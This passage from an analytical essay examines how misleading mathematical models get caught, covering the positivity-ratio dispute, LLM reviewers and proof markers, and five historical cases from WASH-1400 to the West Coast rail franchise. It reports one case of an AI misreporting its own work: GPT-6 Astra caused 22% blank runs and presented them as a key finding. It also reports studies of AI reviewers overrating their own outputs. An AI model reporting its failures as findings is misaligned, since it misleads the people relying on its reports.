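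A correction then withdrew the model and the predictions based on it, but not the rest of the 2005 paper. The 2004 paper, published in a different journal, later received an expression of concern, according to Retraction Watch's *"Positivity ratio" research now subject to an expression of concern*.

Fredrickson kept the claim that higher ratios go with better mental health, within limits, which is reasonable because her critics had called it plausible. She also maintained that tipping points deserved further testing. This is harder to defend, because the withdrawn model had been the only reason to expect a tipping point. She said her claims had rested on theory, data and mathematical modelling, and that what was left was "perhaps not as compelling". The mathematics had made the data more persuasive, although the data couldn't show a threshold.

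Others defended the mathematics itself and argued that the problem was how Losada had justified and interpreted it. In *Positive psychology and romantic scientism* (2014), Brown, Sokal and Friedman identified some purely mathematical errors but agreed that the central flaws were logical and conceptual. A proof assistant would have confirmed that (470/19 − 17) ÷ (8/3) equals 441/152, or about 2.9013, without detecting those flaws.

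### Mathiness

The economist Paul Romer (2015) calls a related fault "mathiness" in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*. Mathiness mixes words and symbols as a mathematical theory does, but without tying them tightly together, so an author can prove one thing in symbols and claim something else in words.

His main example was a statement by Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate, that knowledge embodied in books, blueprints or machines can't by itself keep an economy growing. Equitable Growth's *Over at Project Syndicate* explains that Lucas stated this as a general truth, but it is true only in models where the return on that kind of capital eventually falls to zero.

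The positivity papers are similarly loose with definitions. In 1999 "emotional space" meant the ratio of positive to negative remarks. By 2004 it meant something "generated by" that ratio, though it still referred to the same Lorenz variable. A reviewer can check for this by writing down what each symbol means where it first appears, then substituting that definition into the conclusion to see whether the conclusion is still true.

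Romer feared that mathiness would drive out real theory, as bad used cars drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. He wrote this years before LLMs made both real theory and mathiness easy to produce.

Economists agreed more readily that mathiness exists than on who was guilty of it. Romer had cited work by Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman on inequality as a leading example. Brad DeLong replied in Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality* that the fault lay with Per Krusell and Tony Smith, the critics Romer was following. A blog post, *From Paul Romer's extended mathiness appendix* (2015), accused Romer of doing the same thing by hiding an unrealistic scenario in a lot of mathematics. They disagreed even though all of them were specialists who could follow the equations. The term "mathiness" is useful when a critic identifies exactly where the text and the equations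 don't match, but otherwise it is mostly an insult.

### Symbols that make an argument clearer

A good objection to judging mathematics by whether the conclusion survives without it is that notation can help people think even when it changes no result. Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics* quotes Paul Samuelson, who did much to make economics mathematical in the 1940s, as saying that expressing mathematical ideas in prose takes "mental gymnastics of a peculiarly depraved type". Romer did not oppose mathematics either. *Paul Romer on mathiness* (2015) quotes him recalling a time when theorists took pride in using it with clarity and precision.

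The positivity dispute includes an example of helpful notation. Two later studies had found weak signs that the benefits of a higher ratio of positive (P) to negative (N) emotions levelled off. This ratio can rise without limit, but a questionnaire score stops at its maximum, so a graph of one against the other must eventually bend. Brown and colleagues replaced P/N with P/(P + N), the share of emotions that are positive, so ratios of 1, 3 and 9 became 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Most of the bend disappeared, although the new variable contains the same information.

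Changing the notation corrected a mistake without adding any data, so the test for notation should be whether it lets a reader see or check something that would be hard to see in words. The 2005 paper fails as much for showing too little mathematics as for showing too much. It never explained where 24.7368 came from or how that led to 2.9013. When Brown, Sokal and Friedman wrote out the whole formula, anyone could see the arbitrary numbers in it.

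### Who can run which test

| Test | What it needs | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Totals and units | The published figures and a calculator | Anyone |
| 2. Possible statistics | Sample sizes, means and test statistics | Anyone for GRIM; someone who knows statistics for what statcheck flags |
| 3. One-line rule | The model's inputs and outputs | Anyone with a spreadsheet, if the authors publish both |
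| 4. Moving the inputs | The formula, or the code of a large model | Anyone for a short formula; otherwise a programmer |
| 5. Known and absurd cases | The same | The same, though known answers may take a specialist |
| 6. Tracing inputs | The cited sources and some patience | Anyone can find a missing source; judging a measurement takes a specialist |
| 7. What would count against it | The study's design, and often the raw data | Anyone can ask; answering usually takes a specialist |

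Existing software does only small parts of this checking. *Kurate* (2026), which proposes a broader system, notes that tools such as statcheck each do one type of check. *How Transparent and Reproducible Are Studies That Use Animal Models* points out that statcheck also misses results that aren't in psychology's standard format.

The most important step is to notice that something needs explaining and take it to someone who can follow the mathematics. A non-specialist who can run only the first few tests can still do this, as Brown did when he wrote to Sokal. Authors can make checking much easier by publishing their formula in full, with its code, inputs and raw data. Fredrickson and Losada could once have looked up figures in the students' raw data, but three critics who didn't have the data had to estimate those figures from a few averages.

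## Can AI reviewers do the checking?

An LLM can read a paper in a minute, so editors may want to use one for the tests that reviewers have no time for. It could give the paper an overall judgement, usually a score with reasons, or carry out a specific check, such as recomputing a table or looking for a counterexample to a claim. An editor can use a calculator to confirm an LLM's report that a column of percentages adds up to 94, but has to read the paper to know whether a score of 7 out of 10 is fair.

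### Scores for whole papers

Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, had five models review 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences. By varying the instructions, they collected 11,000 reviews, which they compared with the human reviews. The models' ratings were more positive and less varied than the humans', and the models expressed too much confidence in their ratings.

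The models differed greatly in other ways. In this table, a review "engages with the mathematics" if it discusses a specific equation or formal result. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect, and the last column covers papers from 2025 only:

| Reviewer | Reviews that engage with the mathematics | Agreement with human ratings (ICLR) | Share of human-noted weaknesses also found |
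|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 42.7% | 0.34 (with each other) | – |
| GPT-5 | 75.8% | 0.36 | 93% |
| Qwen | 68.6% | 0.22 | 84% |
| OpenReviewer | 40.3% | 0.32 | 73% |
| Gemma | 32.9% | 0.21 | 77% |
| DeepSeek | 28.6% | 0.14 | 70% |

GPT-5 discussed the mathematics in about two-thirds of its reviews even when the human reviewer had not. This makes it look thorough, but the measure counts comments on equations whether they are right or wrong.

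GPT-5's agreement with the human ratings is less impressive than it seems, because the human reviewers hardly agreed with each other. Its training data may also have included some of the original reviews, since they are public and the papers go back to 2021.

GPT-5 was at least fairly consistent. When the researchers changed the instructions, its two sets of ratings for the ICLR papers had an agreement of 0.76. For the other models, agreement was near zero or negative, so their scores depended more on the wording of the instructions than on the paper.

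Żurawicki and colleagues emphasise that LLMs often overlook weaknesses that humans noticed. That is true of the average model, which missed about a fifth of them, but GPT-5 missed only 7%. The difficulty with GPT-5 is at the other end. It listed 10.2 weaknesses per paper, while humans listed 5.6, so roughly half of its list consisted of points that the human reviewer hadn't made. Some of those may be real problems that the human missed and others may be false alarms. The study did not check which, and an author who receives ten objections needs to know. (Two of the competing models, Qwen and Gemma, also extracted the weaknesses and matched them up, so the percentages themselves rest partly on AI judgement.)

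### Kindness to weak papers

Many human reviewers already write with an LLM's help. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from an LLM, and called a text LLM-aided if the estimate was above 15%.

At ICLR, LLM-aided reviews were more lenient than other reviews towards all weak papers, and LLM-aided papers gained more from this because they were more often weak. On ICLR's scale of 1 to 10, LLM-aided reviews scored LLM-aided papers 0.63 points higher than other reviews did, and papers written without much AI help 0.25 points higher. To test whether the difference was favouritism, the researchers set aside one human review of each paper as a rough measure of quality and compared the remaining reviews. Among papers that the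 set-aside review had scored 3 or less, LLM-aided reviews gave scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other reviews. Among good papers the gap disappeared. LLM-aided papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group but only 2.2% of the strongest.

This convincingly explains most of the gap, though perhaps not all of it. The comparisons within each quality group included between 29 and 173 LLM-aided papers, too few to rule out a modest bias, and in one regression the team found some extra leniency toward LLM-aided papers of middling quality.

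Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an older model, write reviews with no human involved. Nearly all its scores fell between 6 and 7, however good or bad the paper was. An editor could correct for a reviewer that always scored papers one point too high, but can't tell good papers from bad ones when they all get about the same score.

Reviewers who wrote with an LLM's help still distinguished weak papers from strong ones, though less sharply than those who wrote without one. They may have lowered the LLM's score, asked it to be more critical, or used it only to write up an opinion they already had. We can't tell from the data which of these happened, and people who choose to use an LLM may review differently even without it.

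GPT-4o was generous as a reviewer but strict when making final decisions. When the researchers gave it the existing reviews of 230 papers and asked for a final decision on each, it accepted 44, while the conference had accepted 107. An editor who adjusted these decisions to offset its generosity as a reviewer would have accepted even fewer papers, moving further from the conference's decisions.

### Marking proofs

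Proofs are a better test of an AI reviewer than whole papers, because experts can usually tell whether a proof is right. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 AI-written proofs for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight people with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs, and seven LLMs marked the same ones. A score of at least 0.9 out of 1 counted as a pass.

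The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the most accurate of the AI markers, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of them. The published rates also give the number of false alarms, meaning sound proofs that the marker rejected. Per 1,000 proofs, of which 677 are sound and 323 flawed:

| AI marker | Flawed proofs caught | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs rejected | Chance that a passed proof is sound |
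|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 200 | 123 | 59 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 195 | 128 | 83 | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 | 242 | 17 | 73% |

Overall, 68% of the proofs were sound, and a pass from Llama 4 Maverick raises that chance very little. A pass from GPT-5.2 Pro raises it more, but one in six of the proofs it passed was flawed.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare, as they hopefully are in published work. Suppose a journal ran GPT-5.2 Pro on 1,000 published proofs, 50 of them flawed, and the same rates applied. It would flag 31 of the flawed proofs and about 83 of the sound ones, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be false. The warnings could still be useful, because an editor would have 114 proofs to reread instead of 1,000, but it would be reckless to retract papers based on them alone.

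Stricter instructions made little difference. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second marking scheme that penalised using advanced theorems without proof, the correlation between its marks and the experts' fell from 0.69 to 0.67. AI markers also tended to be too generous in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, but several were too harsh in complex analysis, where they penalised proofs for leaving out steps that experts take for granted.

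These markers date from 2025. The best current models are much more likely to acknowledge when their own proofs have failed, so they may well be better at spotting failed proofs written by others. But that is a different task and needs to be tested separately.

### One claim at a time

Koren's workflow for economic theory, published in June 2026, replaces the overall mark with specific checks. One model writes out a claim, its conditions and a full proof. A second model, from a different company, then looks for a counterexample or a step that doesn't follow. If the claim implies something that a computer can calculate, a program calculates it separately. Unproved steps go on a running list, which also gives the reason when a check settles or rejects a step. The finished paper includes this list as an appendix.

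An error from Koren's test problem shows how the first two checks work. Instructors may inflate grades to attract students, and the models had to design payments that remove the temptation. In the resulting scheme, an instructor whose course attracts a share s of the students receives −β·log s plus an amount that depends only on the other instructors' grades. Here β is how much instructors care about enrolment. The first model's answer implied that the payments could be made to add up to zero, so the university would need no subsidy. The second model showed that this is impossible.

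With two courses, a calculator is enough to see why. Call the average grades g₁ and g₂, and let f(g₁, g₂) = β·(log s₁ + log s₂). For the payments to cancel, f must always equal an amount that depends only on g₁ plus an amount that depends only on g₂. Any such sum satisfies

f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1)

because the same four amounts appear on both sides. Now set β to 1 and suppose, as Koren's model allows, that equal grades split the students evenly while a one-point difference splits them 73% to 27%. The left side is then −2.77 and the right side −3.25. The two sides differ, so the payments can't always cancel.

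The first model's other two false claims were just as plausible. One was that a property holds in every case, when it holds only on average. The other was that a special construction was needed to get a property that the standard method already had.

The second model also raised many false alarms, such as objections to standard conventions or to a lack of generality that the problem didn't need. Koren therefore checks the algebra before accepting or dismissing each objection. The valid objections gave a concrete counterexample or identified a particular faulty step. Koren gives no rate for valid objections or false alarms, and one person did all the sorting, so the workflow shows that such checks can catch real errors but not how many they miss.

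### Two checks that miss the same errors

Suppose a set of papers contains 100 errors and each of two checks misses 20% of them. If the misses are independent, the second check catches 80% of the 20 errors that got past the first, and 4 remain. If both checks miss exactly the same errors, all 20 remain and the second check was a waste of time. Most real pairs fall somewhere between. When each check misses a share m, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

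m² + ρ·m·(1 − m)

With m at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, that is 12%, so half the benefit of the second check is gone.

An author and a reviewer built on the same model are likely to have a high ρ, because a model that produces a faulty step as an author will tend to accept it as a reviewer. Models may also overrate their own work more generally. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models were no less biased towards their own work and were sometimes more so.

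On proofs, however, Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no such preference. After accounting for the experts' marks, they found that AI markers gave proofs from their own model family between 0.014 points less and 0.033 points more, on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be because a proof has to meet an agreed standard, while a research plan or a chart leaves more room for taste. Presentation alone can also change AI reviewers' scores.

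Using a reviewer from another company should lower ρ, though not to zero, so Koren's pairing makes sense. Models from different companies, including the chatbots that agreed on a tariff formula, learned from much the same text. The AI markers also shared a tendency to mark combinatorics generously, which suggests that they have some weaknesses in common. When two separate runs of Claude derived the same formula, Koren considered it more credible, but less so than if one of the derivations had come from a different model.

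Checking the outputs with a program can help more than having another LLM read the write-up. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models. Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A second LLM that read only the write-up might easily have accepted the finding. A short program that counted the blank answers and compared each run's length with the limit would have exposed the mistake, whichever model wrote the program.

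## Which misleading models were caught, and by what?

AI reviewers have too short a record to show which misleading models they would catch, so this section looks at models caught by people. Five cases between 1975 and 2012 are documented well enough to show how people caught them. The cases concern nuclear reactors, the world's energy supply, a shipping channel, the space shuttle and a railway contract. In each case, a government body or research institute relied on a number that looked carefully worked out, and someone later found that it deserved much less trust.

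### One chance in five billion

On 30 October 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, announced the final version of its Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). According to the press release, a person living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident, and nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. The NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), later had to send Congress a statement that repeated these claims and withdrew many of them.

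Nobody could have got such numbers by counting accidents. Reactors of this kind had run for several hundred reactor-years without a meltdown, but 300 reactor-years without one only rules out (with 95% confidence) a rate above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. The study's team, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, therefore estimated how often each part of a reactor fails and combined the estimates using event trees and fault trees. An event tree traces the possible consequences of one failure, while a fault tree traces a bad outcome back to everything that could cause it. The team studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others.

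Multiplying the chances of several failures works only if the failures are independent. A fire or an earthquake can disable several safety systems at once, so the team needed a way to allow for shared causes. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, describe what it did for three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the reactor. The figures imply a 1 in 10,000 chance that any one rod fails:

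- If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹².
- If one failure in every hundred takes the other rods with it, the chance is 10⁻⁴ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁶.
- The team multiplied these two results and took the square root, which gives √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

No property of control rods justifies using the square root. An ordinary average of the same two results is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher than the square root gives. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

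They also thought this step had attracted so much criticism partly because it was easy to state mathematically, and not because it mattered more than the others. A later estimate by NRC staff supports them. In 659 reactor-years of experience, one reactor's emergency shutdown system had failed a test. With monthly tests, such a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance that the system won't work when needed is 1/659 × 2/52, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵. By this estimate, the figure in WASH-1400 was too low by a factor of four to five, which is a serious error but much smaller than a factor of 500.

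The team made a simpler mistake about a real fire, at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. Four relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours because their shared air supply ran out. The team treated that time as the average of a random process and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just done 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of doing 500 on the next one.

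The NRC set up the review group in July 1977, after House committee chairman Morris Udall wrote to the agency with misgivings about the study. Harold Lewis, a physicist, led its seven members, who included past critics and defenders of the study and people new to the dispute. They spent a year taking testimony and reading the report, which was nearly a foot thick. They found it very hard to follow any of its calculations from beginning to end.

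They could not tell whether WASH-1400 had put the risk too high or too low, but they were certain that it had understated the uncertainty. It gave its result as accurate to within a factor of 5, and they thought the true factor was larger but could not say how much larger. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed when an interviewer asked whether this meant that the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were.

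The executive summary drew harsher criticism because politicians and the public read it. Its charts compared deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from other causes, but counted only the early reactor deaths and left out cancers that would appear years later. Reviewers of the draft had repeatedly asked for the label "early fatalities", but the team had not responded.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. It told its staff to send the Lewis report to everyone known to have a copy of WASH-1400. But it kept the method, mainly for comparing designs and ranking possible accidents, as Lewis and colleagues had recommended. They had complained that the NRC was neglecting one of the study's most useful findings, that small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk. Ten weeks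 after the NRC's statement, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

Others had found many of the same faults much earlier. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, had published reviews of the study in 1975 and maintained that Lewis had found little that was new. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, prepared by a contractor, agreed that the study's error bars were too small and put the shortfall at a factor of 13. Unlike Lewis, it estimated that WASH-1400 had most likely overstated the risk itself by a factor of 12. Another industry report, summarised in *WASH-1400* (1981), held that the error bounds were not necessarily "greatly understated", which seems inconsistent with a shortfall of a factor of 13.

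The regulator's own staff had been much less critical. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing sent Rasmussen their comments on the draft. The staff thought the draft was optimistic about some consequences of an accident, but were in "substantial agreement" with its conclusion that the risk was very low.

### A hand calculator and 225 person-years

In 1981 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna with scientists from both sides of the Cold War, published *Energy in a Finite World*. The study took seven years, 225 person-years of work and about $6.5 million. It described the world's energy supply up to 2030 in two scenarios, one with high economic growth and one with low. The study's leaders drew what they called robust conclusions from these scenarios. One of the conclusions implied building a nuclear power station every few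 days for fifty years.

The scenarios came from three computer models, which covered energy demand, energy supply and the effects on the economy. According to the documentation, analysts passed results from one model to the next, repeating the cycle until everything was consistent. The supply model, MESSAGE, was a linear program. It chose the cheapest mix of fuels that met demand within limits the analysts set, such as how much coal a region could mine each year.

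Bill Keepin came to the institute in 1981 to study these models and gave up his original project when he noticed problems with them. Keepin (1983), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, treated the models as a black box and tried to predict their output from their input with a hand calculator. For oil in a region made up mainly of western Europe, Japan and Australia, he proceeded as follows:

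1. The inputs gave the region 17.48 terawatt-years of cheap oil, at about $12 a barrel, and a limit on how much it could extract each year. He assumed that it would extract as much as the limit allowed.
2. When the cheap oil ran out, shortly after 2020, he switched to the next cheapest kind.
3. He added imports, again at the highest level that the inputs allowed.

He drew these amounts as curves and plotted the published scenario on top. The points fell almost exactly on the curves. For coal and natural gas he didn't have to work out when to switch, because the scenario followed the input limits. The low scenario gave nearly the same result as the high one.

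In the removal test, taking the computer models away barely changed the energy supply projections, so support for the projections had to come from the limits and costs that people had entered.

Keepin also found that small changes to those inputs could produce very different scenarios. A linear program assigns all the available demand to the cheapest option until that option reaches a limit, even if the next one costs only a little more. Fast breeder reactors, which make new fuel as they run, had a large role in the scenarios because of a 2% cost advantage that started 25 years in the future. Keepin calculated that if nuclear power cost 16% more and coal extraction could rise by 7%, nuclear power would disappear from North America's low scenario by 2030.

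Wolf Häfele, who had led the study, and his colleague Hans-Holger Rogner published a rebuttal, *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (1984). They argued that Keepin had misunderstood the models' purpose, which was to keep a huge set of assumptions consistent, not to forecast. They said the answer naturally looked easy once coal experts had painstakingly worked out how much each region could mine and ship. They added that everybody who used linear programs knew the results could flip.

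They then put Keepin's changes into MESSAGE and found a real mistake. His 7% was the increase in coal over the whole fifty years. By 2030 it meant raising the yearly limit from 2,000 to 2,788 gigawatt-years, or 39%. They ran both versions, with these results for North America's low scenario in 2030:

| Change to the inputs | Nuclear electricity, gigawatt-years | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 491 | – |
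| Nuclear costs up 16%, coal limit up 7% | 160 | −67% |
| Nuclear costs up 16%, coal limit up 39% by 2030 | 17 | −97% |

Häfele and Rogner stressed that nuclear power survived in both reruns, so Keepin was wrong to say it disappeared entirely. But the milder change still removed two-thirds of it. Nobody in 1981 could have known the cost of a reactor in 2030 to within 16%, so their own rerun supports his main complaint.

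Häfele and Rogner's point about consistency is stronger. A model can usefully check that regions don't plan to import more oil than others export, without predicting anything. They said the conclusions were robust because of the rest of the study, where researchers had examined resources, land and other constraints. In that case the conclusions depended on those researchers' judgement, and the study should have said so plainly. The documentation gave a different impression. Häfele and Rogner wrote that they had never claimed the loop of models was formally closed, but Keepin quotes the documentation as saying that "the main model loop is closed with IMPACT", the economic model.

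Keepin's critique appeared in a journal in 1984 as *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios*. Schrattenholzer (1992) noted in *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992* that other articles still used the scenarios as a bad example.

### A deeper Delaware

Railways and utilities fought over the Army Corps of Engineers' benefit-cost ratios around 1940. The Corps was still producing them in February 1992, when it reported that deepening the Delaware River's shipping channel from 40 to 45 feet was economically justified and claimed benefits of $40.1 million a year.

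Members of Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for them, to examine the study. GAO's *Delaware River Deepening Project* (2002) identified miscalculations, invalid assumptions and badly outdated information in the estimate of benefits, and concluded that the study was not a reliable basis for a decision. The auditors found credible support for only about $13.3 million a year in benefits. GAO repeated that figure in *Corps of Engineers*, its later testimony about several Corps projects. FreightWaves' *GAO slaps Corps of Engineers for faulty planning study actions* compares it with the Corps's estimate of $40.1 million.

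The Corps had good evidence for only a third of the benefits, though the rest might still have appeared. The difference was large enough to reverse the decision, because any project that costs between $13.3 million and $40.1 million a year passes a benefit-cost test with the higher figure and fails with the lower one. The auditors also expected further corrections to raise the costs.

National Wildlife Federation (2007), a conservation group that opposed the project, quotes GAO's auditors as saying that the Corps's "three-tiered internal review process" did not detect the study's problems. GAO's own report has a section on the Corps's failure to identify major flaws, so the evidence does not rest only on an opponent's choice of quotations.

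Before the report came out, the Corps' director of civil works heard its likely findings and suspended the project on 22 April 2002, according to ENR's *GAO report slams Corps Delaware River project*. The Army agreed that the economics needed a comprehensive reanalysis, which the Corps completed in 2004. GAO (2010) found that the Corps had corrected many of the faults, but that later updates had not checked current shipping conditions on the two trade routes that accounted for all the project's container cargo benefits.

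### A launch every day for 300 years

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. On 28 January 1986, Challenger broke apart during the shuttle program's 25th flight, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission President Reagan appointed to investigate.

Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, found that estimates of the risk ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The high ones came from working engineers and the low ones from management. He translated the managers' figure into something anyone could judge. They were claiming that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. (Dividing 100,000 by 365 gives 274 years.)

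Feynman also looked at the record of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 24. Many of those failures came on early flights of new designs. He thought a mature rocket built with special care might fail less than once in 100 flights, but he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. When NASA officials objected that a vehicle with a crew must have a chance of success very close to 1, Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

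The managers' estimate therefore rested on little that a reviewer could recompute, but it could still be tested against the short flight record. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights was 22% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and 1 in 4,000 if the risk was 1 in 100,000.

Two accidents are harder to attribute to bad luck than one. Shuttle flights resumed in 1988, Columbia was lost in 2003, and the program ended in 2011 after 135 flights in all. If the risk of loss was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance is about one in a million.

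### Seven weeks on the West Coast line

In August 2012 Britain's Department for Transport chose FirstGroup to replace Virgin in running passenger trains on the West Coast Main Line, between London and Glasgow. Train operators earn less in a recession because ticket sales fall, so the department wanted protection in case the operator abandoned the contract. It required each bidder's parent company to provide a loan, as Mills & Reeve's *West Coast* (2013) explains. According to Local Government Lawyer, the operator would forfeit this money if it quit.

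The misleading number in this case was the size of the loan. Officials calculated it with a spreadsheet called the GDP Resilience Model, which estimated how far an operator's revenue would fall if the economy did worse than expected. Its central assumption was an elasticity of 1.4, meaning that revenue falls by 1.4% for each 1% fall in national income per person. A diagram in the appendices to the Laidlaw Inquiry's report shows that other steps in the process used 1.8 or 1.25. If income per person is 5% below forecast, revenue is 7% lower at an elasticity of 1.4 and 9% lower at 1.8. Each figure may have been justified, but a bidder trying to predict its loan would have needed to know how officials converted one into another.

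Virgin challenged the award in court. While preparing their defence, officials found serious errors in the calculation, including in how they had allowed for inflation and passenger numbers. On 3 October, seven weeks after choosing FirstGroup, the transport secretary cancelled the competition. He asked Sam Laidlaw, a businessman who sat on the department's board, to find out what had happened.

Laidlaw confirmed that the model had technical flaws. He also found that officials had not followed their published guidance and had treated bidders inconsistently, according to Out-Law News. The department knew that the process lacked transparency but decided to carry on, accepting the risk of a legal challenge. Forster (2012), in *DfT’s reputation damaged by a calamitous West Coast story*, reports that some officials hid their concerns from senior managers and ministers. The rail minister who approved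 the award had not heard how officials had calculated the loan.

The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) examined the same evidence and criticised unclear responsibilities, stretched resources and inadequate quality assurance. The government agreed to refund all four bidders' costs, an estimated £40 million, and let Virgin run the trains for about two more years. The failure led to new guidance on how British officials should check their models.

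### Did outsiders catch more than internal reviewers?

| Case | Access to the workings | Independence | Reason to look | Method | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-1400 | Full report, though very hard to follow, and a year of testimony | Mixed panel appointed by the regulator | A congressman's doubts | Reworking the statistics and reading the critics | Nearly 3 years |
| IIASA scenarios | Detailed inputs and outputs | A researcher at the institute who had not built the models | Problems he met while using them | Comparing inputs with outputs, then changing the inputs | About 2 years |
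| Delaware channel | The Corps's analysis and data | Congress's auditors | A request from members of Congress | Checking sums, assumptions and the age of the data | 10 years |
| Shuttle risk | NASA's engineers and flight records | A presidential commission | Seven deaths | Comparing the estimate with engineers' views and past flights | About 5 years after the first flight |
| West Coast loan | Everything, since the model was its own | The department itself, then one of its board members | A losing bidder's lawsuit | Rechecking the calculation for court | 7 weeks |

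These cases suggest that outsiders who can see a model's workings and have a reason to object catch more than routine internal review. The Delaware study is the best evidence, since three levels of internal review missed what the auditors found. The reactor study also supports this, because the regulator's staff broadly accepted a result that industry reviewers and the Lewis group both criticised.

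In the other three cases, insiders already knew of problems. NASA's engineers thought the shuttle was about a thousand times more dangerous than their managers did. According to Keepin, early tests at IIASA had revealed serious robustness problems, but the final report did not cite them. Officials at the Department for Transport had concerns and concealed them. An internal review can find a fault and still fail if nobody has to report it. Outside pressure helped in these cases partly by forcing people to disclose what they knew.

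Most of these critics were only partly outsiders. Keepin worked in the institute's building, and the regulator appointed the Lewis group. In the railway case, the people who found the errors were the closest of all to the model. Virgin could not see the whole calculation, but its lawsuit gave officials a strong reason to recheck their work before a judge did.

Access to documentation made a clear difference at IIASA. Keepin notes that an earlier critic of the energy models published a critique in 1981 without the detailed documentation. Keepin had a 570-page volume of it, along with the computer printouts, and could show line by line that the outputs followed the inputs. This is only one comparison, and Keepin may also have been a better or more persistent analyst, but he could not have drawn his curves without the numbers.

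The two reviews of WASH-1400 suggest that criticism also needs someone who is obliged to answer it. By EPRI's account, its reviewers had made most of the same points three years before the Lewis group did, but the NRC withdrew nothing. The Lewis group reported to the NRC's commissioners while powerful congressmen were waiting to hear how the commissioners would respond.

Critics' calculations need the same checking as anyone else's, because people who want to find fault may exaggerate what they find. Keepin described a 39% increase in the coal limit as 7%, which made the scenarios look less stable than they were. Häfele and Rogner found this only because he had published his data in an appendix. EPRI's contractor, working for an industry that owned reactors, concluded that the study had most likely exaggerated their danger.

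Errors that were harder to detect did not obviously take longer to find. Keepin's comparison needed an unusual idea and took about two years. The Corps's miscalculations and old data needed only patient checking, but ten years passed before anyone with the authority to demand a correction checked them.

### The cases that are missing

Five famous failures can't show how often internal review works, because a model that a colleague corrects before publication causes no scandal and usually goes unreported. Nearly every well-known case is therefore one in which internal review failed. For example, few people remember the projects that the Corps's own board rejected, which were more than half of those it considered up to 1979.

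Misleading models that nobody caught are missing too, and they may differ from these five. A reactor study attracts critics because people fear reactors, and a railway contract has losing bidders who can afford lawyers. A model that sets benefits slightly too low for thousands of people may have no opponent with the money to examine it, and a forecast for 2060 can't yet be compared with the outcome. The times in the table therefore cover only errors that came to light, and the average for all errors could be much longer.

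GAO told Congress that all four Corps projects and actions it had reviewed suffered from errors, invalid assumptions and outdated data. Auditors tend to examine projects that somebody has complained about, so these four cases can't show how many official models mislead. To estimate that, auditors would have to choose models at random and examine them as closely as they examined the Delaware study.

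### If an AI system had written the model

WASH-1400 took three years and millions of dollars to produce, and Lewis and colleagues thought few organisations had the resources to review it properly. An AI system could write a report of that length in a day. It could also link every headline figure to the inputs and steps behind it, which a team working on paper in 1975 could hardly have done. A regulator should therefore refuse a long AI-written study that lacks those links. The control rod example also suggests that whenever a result depends on combining a high and a low guess, the system should calculate it in at least two defensible ways and report every answer.

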